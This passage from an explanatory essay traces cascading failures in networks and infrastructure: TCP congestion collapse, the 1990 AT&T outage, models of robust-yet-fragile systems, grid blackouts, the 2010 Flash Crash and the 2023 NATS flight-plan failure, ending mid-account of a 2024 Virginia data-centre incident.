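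They tested the rule by having four computers at the laboratory send a megabyte each to four at the university over one shared link. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and one of the four transfers got about a twelfth of its fair share. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the transfers together used the whole link. Jacobson had chosen the test conditions to provoke congestion, so ordinary users would often have seen a smaller improvement.

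### AT&T, January 1990

AT&T carried about 70% of American long-distance calls, using 114 large computerised switches. On Monday 15 January 1990, about half the calls on its network failed between roughly 2:25 p.m. and 11:30 p.m. The technical report by AT&T (1990) describes how the failure spread:

1. A switch in New York developed a minor hardware fault. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it reset, and sent messages asking connected switches to hold their calls.
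2. When the New York switch recovered, it began sending out calls again. The software in the other switches treated the first of these calls as a sign that New York was back in service, and began to update its records.
3. For several seconds during the update, two call messages arriving within a hundredth of a second of each other could damage data in the processor that connected the receiving switch to the signalling network.
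4. That processor shut down to reset, and a duplicate took over. The duplicate had the same flaw, and another closely spaced pair of messages shut it down too.
5. The receiving switch was now cut off. When it recovered and began sending calls, it put the switches connected to it in the same danger.

*Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reprints an explanation by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. Seese said that each switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. The earlier software double-checked that a switch was back in service, but AT&T removed this step in December 1989 to make switches react faster. AT&T intended the update to improve reliability by giving switches quicker access to a backup signalling network.

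*All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper (Burke, 1995), traces the flaw to one misplaced "break", an instruction to leave a block of code. When a second message arrived too soon, the program skipped the lines that should have handled it and wrote over data it still needed. The error did not show up in AT&T's laboratory tests or in a month of ordinary use that included Christmas. The collapse came on 15 January, a public holiday with lighter traffic than a normal Monday, so heavy demand did not set it off.

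Their standard remedies failed, so the engineers stabilised the network by suspending signalling on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors. The next day they went back to the previous software.

Estimates of lost calls range from Burke's "over 50 million" to about 70 million in Sterling's *Crashing The System*. According to a collection of messages by Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990), AT&T counted 148 million attempted calls that day, of which 83 million went through, leaving 65 million failures. But on a typical business day, 25 to 30 million of 110 million attempts fail, for instance because the line is busy. The outage therefore added roughly 35 to 40 million failed attempts, many of them probably by the same people redialling.

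Many people suspected hackers. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reported that an AT&T spokeswoman denied on the first day that a virus or worm was responsible. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that a spokesman said a day later that the company could not "categorically rule it out" but remained confident that there had been no sabotage. A hacker then phoned journalists to claim that he and some friends had been inside the New York switch at the time. On 24 January, Secret Service agents searched the home of another young hacker and told his mother that he had caused the crash, according to the writer John Perry Barlow. Four months later, nobody had charged the young hacker.

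The evidence for a software fault is much stronger than the evidence for an attack. AT&T's engineers reproduced the failure in a laboratory, and the company had strong commercial reasons not to blame its own code. Seese said the engineers had not yet found the cause of the initial equipment failure in New York. But even if an intruder had caused that small fault, any routine reset might have started the same collapse.

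### What the three collapses had in common

All three networks relied on many machines following the same rules. Every IMP compared sequence numbers in the same way, computers across the internet retransmitted packets too early, and AT&T's switches and their backup processors had the same flaw. The telephone collapse was therefore partly a common-mode failure. Sterling writes that 34 switches running older software escaped the direct effects and saved the network from complete collapse. His account would be good evidence for keeping some variety in a network, but according to both Seese and AT&T's technical report, all the switches had the new software.

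Recovery routines also spread the failures. The ARPANET's corrupted updates probably arose when an IMP resent a packet to make sure it arrived. TCP resent data to replace what was lost, and AT&T's switches reset to clear faults. As a result, the failures could become metastable, continuing after their triggers were gone. IMP 50 was off the network throughout the ARPANET outage, and AT&T's New York switch initially recovered within seconds.

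The three cases differ in how far the software was at fault. Rosen insisted that the ARPANET's routing code "was working correctly", and TCP senders were following a timing rule suggested in the specification, but AT&T's program contained an ordinary coding mistake. An engineer who knew that two closely spaced messages could shut down any switch, and that a recovering switch sends out a burst of messages, might well have predicted the chain reaction. That makes AT&T a weaker example of failure through complexity than the ARPANET, where several unrelated faults had to combine. Congestion collapse is a different kind of exception because Nagle had predicted it, but, as with Michelson's warning before Three Mile Island, not enough of the system was changed in time.

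### Repair and growth

Engineers understood and repaired all three mechanisms, which is evidence against the idea that complex networks must collapse. The internet's later growth is even stronger evidence. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* reports that in 1986 the internet had about 10,000 users and links of 56 kilobits a second. Billions of people use it now, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second is nearly 1,800 times as fast as one of those links.

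Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, credited TCP's congestion control with preventing collapse on the internet of that time. Engineers have kept improving it, and Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes later methods that also respond to rising delays, so senders can slow down before the network loses packets. This supports Leveson's view that good design can remove a hazard even as a system grows, though it offers little evidence about hazards nobody has found yet.

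The telephone companies had less success. AT&T fixed its bug, but on 26 June 1991 a similar breakdown cut off 6.3 million customers in Washington and three nearby states for up to eight hours, Time reported. Investigators again discounted sabotage. Sterling attributes Washington's loss of service that summer to one mistyped character in another company's software. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, regulators then planned to require telephone companies to report failures and to ask them for safeguards to stop failures from spreading.

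Congestion control works only if senders slow down when packets are lost. Floyd describes a simulation in which three TCP transfers shared a link with one sender that ignored losses. That sender's packets also had to cross a second link with only 9% of the first one's capacity. As the sender sped up, the TCP transfers slowed down to make room, but the second link dropped most of that sender's packets. Useful traffic fell from 99% of the shared link's capacity to 11%. Floyd worried that companies might deliberately build such senders, because a program that slows down less looks faster to its users. If competitors copied it, the internet could end up with effectively no congestion control.

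## 1999 to 2012: models of cascades and of systems both robust and fragile

The engineers who repaired the ARPANET and TCP had each dealt with one mechanism in one network. Starting in the late 1990s, physicists and control engineers looked for mechanisms that many networks might share, and built models simple enough to run on a desktop computer. Several of these models produce brittle systems, which the researchers called "robust yet fragile".

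### Tuning a forest against fire

Carlson and Doyle argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that good design can itself make a system both robust and fragile. Their example is a forest, and a very small one is enough to show the idea.

Suppose a forester plants 100 trees in a row and can cut only one firebreak. Lightning starts 90% of fires among the first 20 trees and 10% among the other 80, and a fire burns every tree on its side of the break. With the break in the middle, every fire burns 50 trees. With the break after the twentieth tree, the average loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 trees, the lowest possible, but one fire in ten burns 80 trees. If the weather changes and lightning becomes equally likely everywhere, the forest with the break after the twentieth tree loses an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68 trees per fire, while the forest with the break in the middle still loses 50.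 If a seedling takes root in the firebreak, every fire burns the whole row.

Carlson and Doyle used a square grid of 32 by 32 cells, each either empty or holding one tree. A spark lands on one cell. If there is a tree, the fire burns its whole cluster, meaning every tree it can reach by moving between cells that share a side. The yield is the share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land. Sparks fall mostly near one corner, with a probability for the cell in row i and column j proportional to

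2^−[((1 + i/32)/0.4)² + ((0.5 + j/32)/0.2)²]

One way to tune the forest is to start with an empty grid and add one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield.

If the forester plants at random instead, the yield peaks when trees cover roughly 60% of the cells. Above that density, one cluster stretches across the forest and most fires burn nearly everything. The tuned forest reaches a yield above 0.9, because lines of empty cells divide it into compact patches. The patches are small near the dangerous corner and large where sparks are rare. Fire sizes in the tuned forest roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of fires falls as a fixed power of their size. Very large fires are rare, but far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

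Fires in the tuned forest are on average much smaller than in a random one. But a single tree in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch, whereas one extra tree makes little difference in a random forest. And if a forest is tuned for a concentrated pattern of sparks and they begin to fall evenly, large fires become more common than small ones.

Carlson and Doyle said they did not mean their model to represent any real system, but they thought computer networks shared its features. The internet of the time coped well with changes in traffic or the loss of a router (a machine that forwards packets), but was extremely sensitive to software bugs. AT&T's network in 1990 fits this description, because its engineers had prepared for broken switches but not for a misplaced instruction in the recovery software.

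Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, later argued that a system's highly structured design and its robust yet fragile behaviour are "inevitably intertwined". The forest model supports a weaker claim. A designer can plant fewer trees than the optimum and use the space for extra firebreaks, which reduces the yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solved a version of the model exactly and found that a designer who gives extra weight to large losses can make disastrous fires far less likely. The fragility therefore depends partly on what the designer chooses to optimise. Still, some trade-off may be unavoidable. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, showed that networks with linear dynamics, the kind May studied, cannot have the best possible robustness and the best possible performance at once.

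The power law is the less convincing part of the theory. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle's generalised model has to assume three other power laws to produce one for the sizes of failures. The internet, unlike their forest, also has no single designer. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) divided the forest among many owners who each looked after their own interests. With more owners, the forest kept much of its robustness and became less sensitive to a change in the pattern of lightning. A network that many companies design separately may therefore be less finely tuned, and less brittle, than Carlson and Doyle's forest.

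### Does the internet depend on a few hubs?

A rival theory explained robustness and fragility by the pattern of connections. In a scale-free network, the number of links per node follows a power law, so most nodes have one or two links while a few hubs have very many. A simple way to grow one is to add nodes one at a time, linking each to a few existing nodes with probability proportional to the number of links they already have.

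Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, grew a scale-free network with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, and compared it with a network of the same size whose links were placed at random. They removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. When 5% of the nodes failed at random, the average in the scale-free network hardly changed, because almost all the failed nodes had few links. When they removed the 5% with the most links, the average doubled. In the random network, there was little difference between removing the most-linked nodes and removing nodes at random.

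Albert and colleagues then ran the same test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each standing for a network run by one organisation. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing around 3% of the nodes, again starting with the best-connected, broke the map into fragments. They thought this explained why router faults so rarely caused global outages, and warned that attackers could exploit the best-connected nodes.

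Five years later, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the internet's routers are not arranged like this. They drew four small networks that matched in how many links each node had but differed in which nodes were linked. In one, the most heavily linked nodes formed the core. In another, modelled on the American academic network Abilene, those nodes sat at the edge and gathered traffic from individual users, while the core was a sparse mesh of fast routers with few links each.

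Engineers have practical reasons to build the second kind. A router can handle only so many packets a second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so companies have reason to combine traffic before sending it across the country. When Doyle and colleagues applied these limits, the Abilene-like network could carry 576 billion bits a second and the hub-centred one only 4.9 billion, because its hubs became bottlenecks. Removing a heavily linked router at the edge of the Abilene-like network cut off only local users. Even after considerable damage, that network carried more traffic than the intact hub-centred one.

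Doyle and colleagues established that the number of links per node doesn't determine how a network fails. But part of their disagreement with Albert and colleagues arose because Albert's group used a map of connections between organisations, while Doyle's group studied physical routers. A company can be a hub on a map of organisations even though its routers form a well-protected mesh. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* later extended the criticism to maps of organisations. It rewired three of them in various ways and also found that the distribution of links was not enough to predict their robustness.

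Doyle's group argued that the internet's real fragility was in its software. Routing protocols are designed to send traffic around machines that stop responding. They handle machines that keep running but misbehave much less well, a kind of failure Doyle and colleagues called "failing on". Their examples were attacks such as worms, but IMP 50's corrupted updates had the same effect in 1980 without an attacker.

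### Internet engineers argue for simplicity

Engineers who ran large networks reached some of the same conclusions from experience. *Some Internet Architectural Guidelines and Philosophy* (Bush and Meyer, 2002) named complexity as the main obstacle to making networks larger efficiently. It was published as RFC 3439, part of a numbered series of memos in which internet engineers publish standards and, as in this case, advice.

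Bush and Meyer argued that small events can have very large effects in big networks, and that the parts of a system often become more dependent on one another as it grows. They cited Perrow and used the AT&T collapse as an example of tight coupling. In a section titled "Optimization Considered Harmful", they wrote that past a certain point, making a system more efficient adds complexity and ties its components more closely together, which makes it less reliable. They also borrowed from Willinger and Doyle the idea of a spiral in which complexity added for robustness creates weaknesses that call for still more complexity, which is close to Cook's argument about remedies. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, later made this the centre of a general theory, arguing that highly evolved systems are complex mainly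 because they need to be robust.

The memo's practical advice includes keeping the effects of local changes local and adding randomness so that machines don't all act at the same moment. Bush and Meyer also defended running links at less than half their capacity, a practice others called wasteful. They regarded the unused capacity as protection, since congestion in one place can spread and destroy the messages that routers use to keep track of one another.

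Bush and Meyer's evidence is weaker than their advice. They quoted an estimate that human and procedural errors cause 80% of unplanned outages, then treated complexity as the root cause of those outages, which the estimate does not show. They also proposed that a system's chance of being stable falls in proportion to its number of components. Perrow's assembly line is a counterexample, and they conceded that there was no agreed way to measure a network's complexity.

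### A cascade of overloads, worked by hand

How much spare capacity a network needs became a question for a model by Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load L is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where L is the load on a normal day and α is the margin. If α is 0.5, each node can carry half as much again as usual. Bush and Meyer's rule of half-empty links corresponds to an α of about 1. To run the model, remove one node, find the new shortest paths and recount the loads. Then remove every node whose load exceeds its capacity, and repeat until none does. The result is G, the largest group of nodes that are still connected, as a share of the original network.

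A cascade can occur in a network of only 11 nodes. In one example, two exchanges, W and E, each have three telephones. The short route between the exchanges runs through one relay, A, and the long route runs through two, B1 next to W and B2 next to E. All 11 devices exchange traffic, and a path adds to a node's load only if it passes through the node without starting or ending there.

A's load is 16, because each of the four devices on W's side (the exchange and its telephones) communicates with each of the four on E's side, and all these paths take the short route. B1's load is 4, because it carries only the paths between B2 and the four devices on W's side. B2's load is also 4, by symmetry.

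| Node | Normal load | Capacity if α = 0.5 | Load after A fails | Load after B1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 24 | – | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 6 | 20 | – |
| B2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| W | 25 | 37.5 | 21 | 21 |
| E | 25 | 37.5 | 21 | 26 |

If A fails, its 16 paths move to the long route. B1 and B2 then each have a load of 20 but a capacity of only 6, so both fail and the two sides are disconnected. The largest group left is an exchange with its three telephones, so G is 4/11, or 36%. If B1 fails first, A's load rises only to 20, which is within its capacity, so nothing else fails. To survive the loss of A, the network would need an α of 4, so that the little-used relays could carry five times their normal load.

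Motter and Lai found the same difference in networks of about 5,000 nodes. In a scale-free network with α at 0.2, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little. Removing any node from a network in which each had exactly three links also did little, even with α as low as 0.05. On a map of the internet with 6,474 nodes, random failures rarely started a cascade once α was above 0.05, but removing one chosen node could disconnect more than 20% of the map with α as high as 0.4.

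Motter and Lai framed these results as a warning about attacks, but the calculation is the same if the busiest node fails by accident. The danger of an accidental cascade therefore depends on how often such nodes fail, which the model does not cover. The model also leaves out Jacobson's method of slowing senders. An overloaded node disappears for good, and the traffic it carried does not decrease.

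### When two networks depend on each other

Power stations need computer networks to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) studies two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

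The model begins with some nodes removed at random from network A, along with their partners in network B. A breaks into pieces, and every node outside the largest piece fails, along with its partner in B. B then breaks up in the same way, which causes more nodes in A to fail. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

For large networks with randomly placed links, the outcome follows from one equation. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the first failure, and M the share still working at the end. For a single network,

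M = p(1 − e^(−kM))

and for two interdependent networks,

M = p(1 − e^(−kM))²

M can be found by starting with p, putting that value into the right-hand side, and repeating with each new answer until it stops changing. The square appears because a node has to belong to the largest group in both networks. When M is small, the expression in brackets is close to kM. In a single network, the right-hand side is then close to pkM, so a small group can hold together as long as pk is greater than 1. In the interdependent pair, the right-hand side is close to pk²M², which is less than M when M is small enough, so a small group shrinks to nothing. The pair therefore ends up with either a large working group or none.

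With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The exact threshold for the pair is p = 2.4554/k, compared with 1/k for a single network. When k is 4, the pair collapses after losing about 39% of its nodes, while a single network lasts until it has lost 75%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, treats this difference between gradual and abrupt breakdown as the main sign of the vulnerability that interdependence creates. An operator would get little warning, because just below the threshold the losses shrink from one round to the next, as if the cascade were dying out, and then grow again until nothing works.

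Interdependence also reverses the advantage of hubs. Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a node in the other that has only one link. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, the pair was more fragile when the number of links varied more from node to node.

The model makes the strong assumption that every node depends completely on one randomly chosen partner and has no battery, spare supplier or manual control. In practice, hospitals and data centres have generators so that they don't depend completely on the grid.

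Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that connections between networks can also help. They used a sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load and land on random nodes one at a time. A node with k links topples when it holds k grains, and sends one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A small share of the grains sent, 1% in the main simulations, vanishes so that sand doesn't build up for ever. A grain topples the node it lands on with probability 1/k, so each toppling causes one more on average. Most cascades soon die out, but a few become enormous.

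Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links within its own network and, with probability p, a link to the other. Raising p from almost zero to about 0.075 made a cascade covering more than half of one network about 70% less likely, because the neighbouring network absorbed excess load. Above 0.075 such cascades became more likely again, because more cascades crossed between the networks and the extra links added capacity, which brought more load.

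What was best for one network also differed from what was best for the whole system. The largest cascades across both networks together grew slightly with every added link. Isolating a network best protected it from small cascades but made its largest ones more likely. A company that connects to others for its own protection may therefore add a little to everybody else's risk, though connections alone do not make a growing internet fragile.

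### What power grids show

Power grids are a good test for these models, because many of the researchers had grids in mind and because grid failures are recorded. On 14 August 2003, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Brummitt and colleagues note that the failure spread from a grid in Ohio to Michigan and then to Ontario and New York. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that it began when three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed to cut back. None of the three was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was at only 44%. A software fault had silenced the alarms in FirstEnergy's control room, so the operators didn't realise what was happening. Rerouted power overloaded other lines only after these failures, and the final, fast part of the cascade took about seven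 minutes.

Motter and Lai's rule describes the later stages of the 2003 blackout fairly well but would not have predicted its start, because in their model, once the first node has failed, no other node fails while its load is below its capacity. The blackout is closer to one of Perrow's system accidents, since a software fault and untrimmed trees combined in a tightly coupled grid, though the task force also blamed the utility for avoidable mistakes.

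In the published version of their paper, Buldyrev and colleagues used the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as their example of power stations and communication networks bringing each other down. The European grid operators' inquiry explained the collapse more simply, without invoking an internet failure. A line in Switzerland failed after a discharge to a tree, a second failed 24 minutes later, and Italy then lost its remaining connections to its neighbours. The blackout is therefore weak evidence for the interdependence model.

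The records as a whole fit the models better than these two cases do. In *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analysed 15 years of North American blackouts. The frequency of blackouts fell as a power of their size, with an exponent between about −1.3 and −2, depending on how they measured size. With an exponent of −2, blackouts at least ten times as large are ten times as rare, while with −1.3 they are only twice as rare. A planner who assumed that lines fail independently would badly underestimate the risk of a large blackout.

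Carreras and colleagues proposed that power grids drift towards their limits. Growing demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts new investment, and the cycle repeats. But a power law in blackout sizes could have other causes. Carlson and Doyle's tuned forest model also produces a power law, and so might storms, whose own sizes vary enormously. The pattern also doesn't show that blackouts have become more likely as grids have become more complex.

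Maps of connections have been poor predictors of which failures matter. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared two measures based only on connections with the size of the blackout in a model that included the flow of power. Deliberate attacks did more damage than random failures on all three measures, as Albert and colleagues would expect. But for individual failures the measures were only mildly correlated, and the worst kind of attack differed between them. Electricity divides among all available paths according to their electrical resistance and related properties, rather than following the shortest one, so a failure can overload a distant line. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledged that their sandpile model also ignores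 these laws of electrical flow.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 exposed a larger gap in the overload models. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. The Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack. Both the inquiry and an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded that voltage rose too high.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and bringing more lines into service. This left many high-voltage lines lightly loaded, which pushes voltage up. Generators in southern Spain then began to disconnect. Some of them had been helping hold the voltage down, so it rose further, and other plants disconnected automatically to protect their equipment. Within half a minute of the first large disconnection, the peninsula had separated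 from the rest of Europe and its grid had collapsed.

According to the Spanish government, the grid operator had scheduled too few conventional plants to control the voltage that day, and several of the scheduled plants controlled it less than the rules required. Most wind and solar plants ran at fixed settings that did not respond to voltage. The grid operator and the power companies blamed each other.

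In Motter and Lai's model, lightly loaded lines are the safe ones. A grid planner who checked only for overloads would have seen the reduced exports as extra margin. The highly optimised forest is a better comparison for the Spanish blackout, because automatic disconnection was a sensible way to protect each plant from a local fault but did harm when the whole region had the same problem at once. Large electricity users can also disconnect together, as data centres in northern Virginia did in 2024. The damage in Spain was temporary. Engineers restarted the grid in sections, with help from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, and had restored the transmission network by about four the next morning.

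## 2010 to 2025: automated systems under conditions they were not built for

In Carlson and Doyle's model, a forest tuned to one pattern of sparks burned badly when the pattern changed. Between 2010 and 2025, automated systems in a futures market, an air traffic control centre, a power grid and a taxi fleet failed in conditions their designers had not prepared for. Official investigators or the operators have published detailed accounts of each failure.

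### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures markets.

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. Buyers' standing offers for the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The rest happened quickly:

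1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in its shares. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand between them, so by 2:41 they were selling too.
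3. Their trading raised the market's volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster.
4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely by passing the same ones back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Buyers' offers fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.
5. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

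This time the company sold the contracts in 20 minutes. It had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time.

The algorithm treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. A simplified calculation shows how this could make the sale feed on itself. Let S be the algorithm's sales in one minute and V the volume that would have been traded without it. If each contract it sells changes hands n times within the minute, then

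Sₜ₊₁ = 0.09(V + nSₜ)

This has the same form as Jacobson's equation for queues, with 0.09n in place of γ. Sales settle at about a tenth of V if n is 1 and about a fifth if n is 6, so the algorithm sells twice as fast in the second case even though no new buyer has arrived. If n is 12 or more, sales grow without limit.

The fall spread to individual shares by another route. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. At about 2:45, many of these systems paused, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. For some orders, the only quotes left were placeholders, which firms had entered at absurd prices because a rule required them to always quote a price. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier,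 some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The exchange's pause helped because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment, which gave buyers time to gather. Firms that paused on their own made the crash worse, because each removed an offer to buy while others went on selling. After the crash, regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, these stopped trading in shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard for traders to price funds whose shares were not trading.

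The high-frequency traders' programs did not malfunction in 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-Mini trade to compare 6 May with the three days before. It found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change during the crash. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of what the mutual fund company was selling. Traders whose behaviour served the market well on ordinary days could not absorb a sale that large and fast, a clear example of brittleness. But the official report drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not independent evidence.

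### Did a manipulator cause the crash?

The official report explained the crash without an attacker. In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with manipulating the E-Mini market and contributing to the conditions behind the crash. According to the complaint, he used an algorithm that typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each at a slightly different price. Placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts them is called spoofing. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices.

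The CFTC announced in 2016 that Sarao had admitted to manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. According to court findings reported by Hedgeweek, his algorithm ran for more than four hours that day, and its orders, worth roughly $170–200 million, made up 20–29% of all the sell orders on display. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

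In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) re-examined the trading. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, and blamed the state of the market combined with the way the mutual fund company sold its contracts.

The timing supports them, since cancelling the orders should have relieved the pressure on prices. Sarao's orders were also only about a twentieth as large as the mutual fund company's sale. But they may have scared off buyers whom the market needed a few minutes later. Sarao manipulated the market on at least 11 other days, and traders had carried out two sales as large as the mutual fund company's in the previous 12 months. None of these led to a crash like this one, so neither his orders nor the sale was enough alone to cause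 it.

This makes the Flash Crash a possible mixed case, like the example of the vandal who cuts the power to one traffic signal. Even if Sarao's orders helped to cause the crash, the market was already fragile. The case also shows that a "no attacker" classification can be unreliable, since Sarao was charged more than four years after the official report.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues measured how often share prices in automated American markets crashed or spiked extremely fast. They counted an event if a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

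Johnson and colleagues also found that the statistical pattern changed for events shorter than about a second, which are too fast for people to react to. They interpreted this as a shift from a market of humans and machines to one of machines alone, in which many algorithms crowd into a few similar strategies.

The count shows that very fast price swings were routine, but not that interactions between algorithms caused them. Johnson's group had price data but not the identities of the traders. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) looked at similar events in four volatile months and offered a simpler explanation, a type of order that lets a trader sweep through the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. One large order of this kind can produce ten falls in a row without a chain reaction. The count also doesn't show that trading became riskier overall, because a slower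 market could not have produced events this fast. Later experiments with simulated markets of AI traders make causes easier to identify, because the researchers know what each trader is doing.

### One flight plan stops two computers

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single valid flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for British airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the fault in detail. NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, published its own investigation.

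The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, added waypoints to the route, as it routinely does, and sent the plan to NATS. Waypoints are places that mark a route, and their names usually have five letters but sometimes three. NATS's software then had to work out which part of the route lay over Britain.

The software found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then searched for the exit point, accepting only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added. The next was DVL, the abbreviation for Deauville in northern France. DVL did appear in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the aircraft's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

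The software shut itself down to avoid sending false information to controllers, and the backup took over. The backup had its own power supply and data connection in a separate room, but it ran the same software. It received the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 the computers processed at busy times.

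The software had already handled more than 15 million flight plans. NATS found that it failed only because one plan combined six features, all of them necessary for the failure. NATS had foreseen the underlying problem, duplicate waypoints, and its design document required the software to handle them. However, the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the necessary code, and neither company found the omission in testing.

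Recovery was slow because of a second interaction. The flight plan was still in a message queue, which sent it again whenever engineers restarted the system. The ARPANET's engineers had the same problem in 1980, when restarted machines picked up the corrupted updates again. NATS's on-site engineers could not identify the cause. A more specialised engineer, on call at home, had to drive in through heavy traffic to restart the hardware, but the restart did not fix the problem. NATS contacted the manufacturer at 12:39, four hours after the failure, and 19 minutes later the manufacturer explained how to isolate the message.

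By then NATS had cut traffic from 360 flights an hour to 60, and it was about to cut it to 30. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and cost an estimated £75–100 million. It caused no safety incidents, so the shutdown did protect safety as intended.

As with AT&T's switches, the failure was partly predictable. No one could easily have predicted this particular flight plan, but an engineer who knew that one unreadable plan could stop the main computer, and that the backup would receive the same plan and run the same program, could have predicted that both would fail. The manufacturer told the review panel that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented this. NATS uses different software in the main and backup systems for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but considered cost a major obstacle to doing the same in other systems.

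The review panel also asked about having more people ready to take over. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, costing £10.75 million a year, could process 80% as many plans as the computers, though with more errors. The panel agreed that hiring them was not justified. Over the system's five years of service, however, those staff would have cost about £54 million, less than the roughly £65 million that airlines alone lost in the failure. The savings and the losses therefore fell largely on different organisations.

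### Data centres that count to three

Shortly after 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Within 82 seconds, data centres had cut the power they drew from the grid by about 1,500 megawatts. In its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces the drop to two automatic schemes that each made sense alone.

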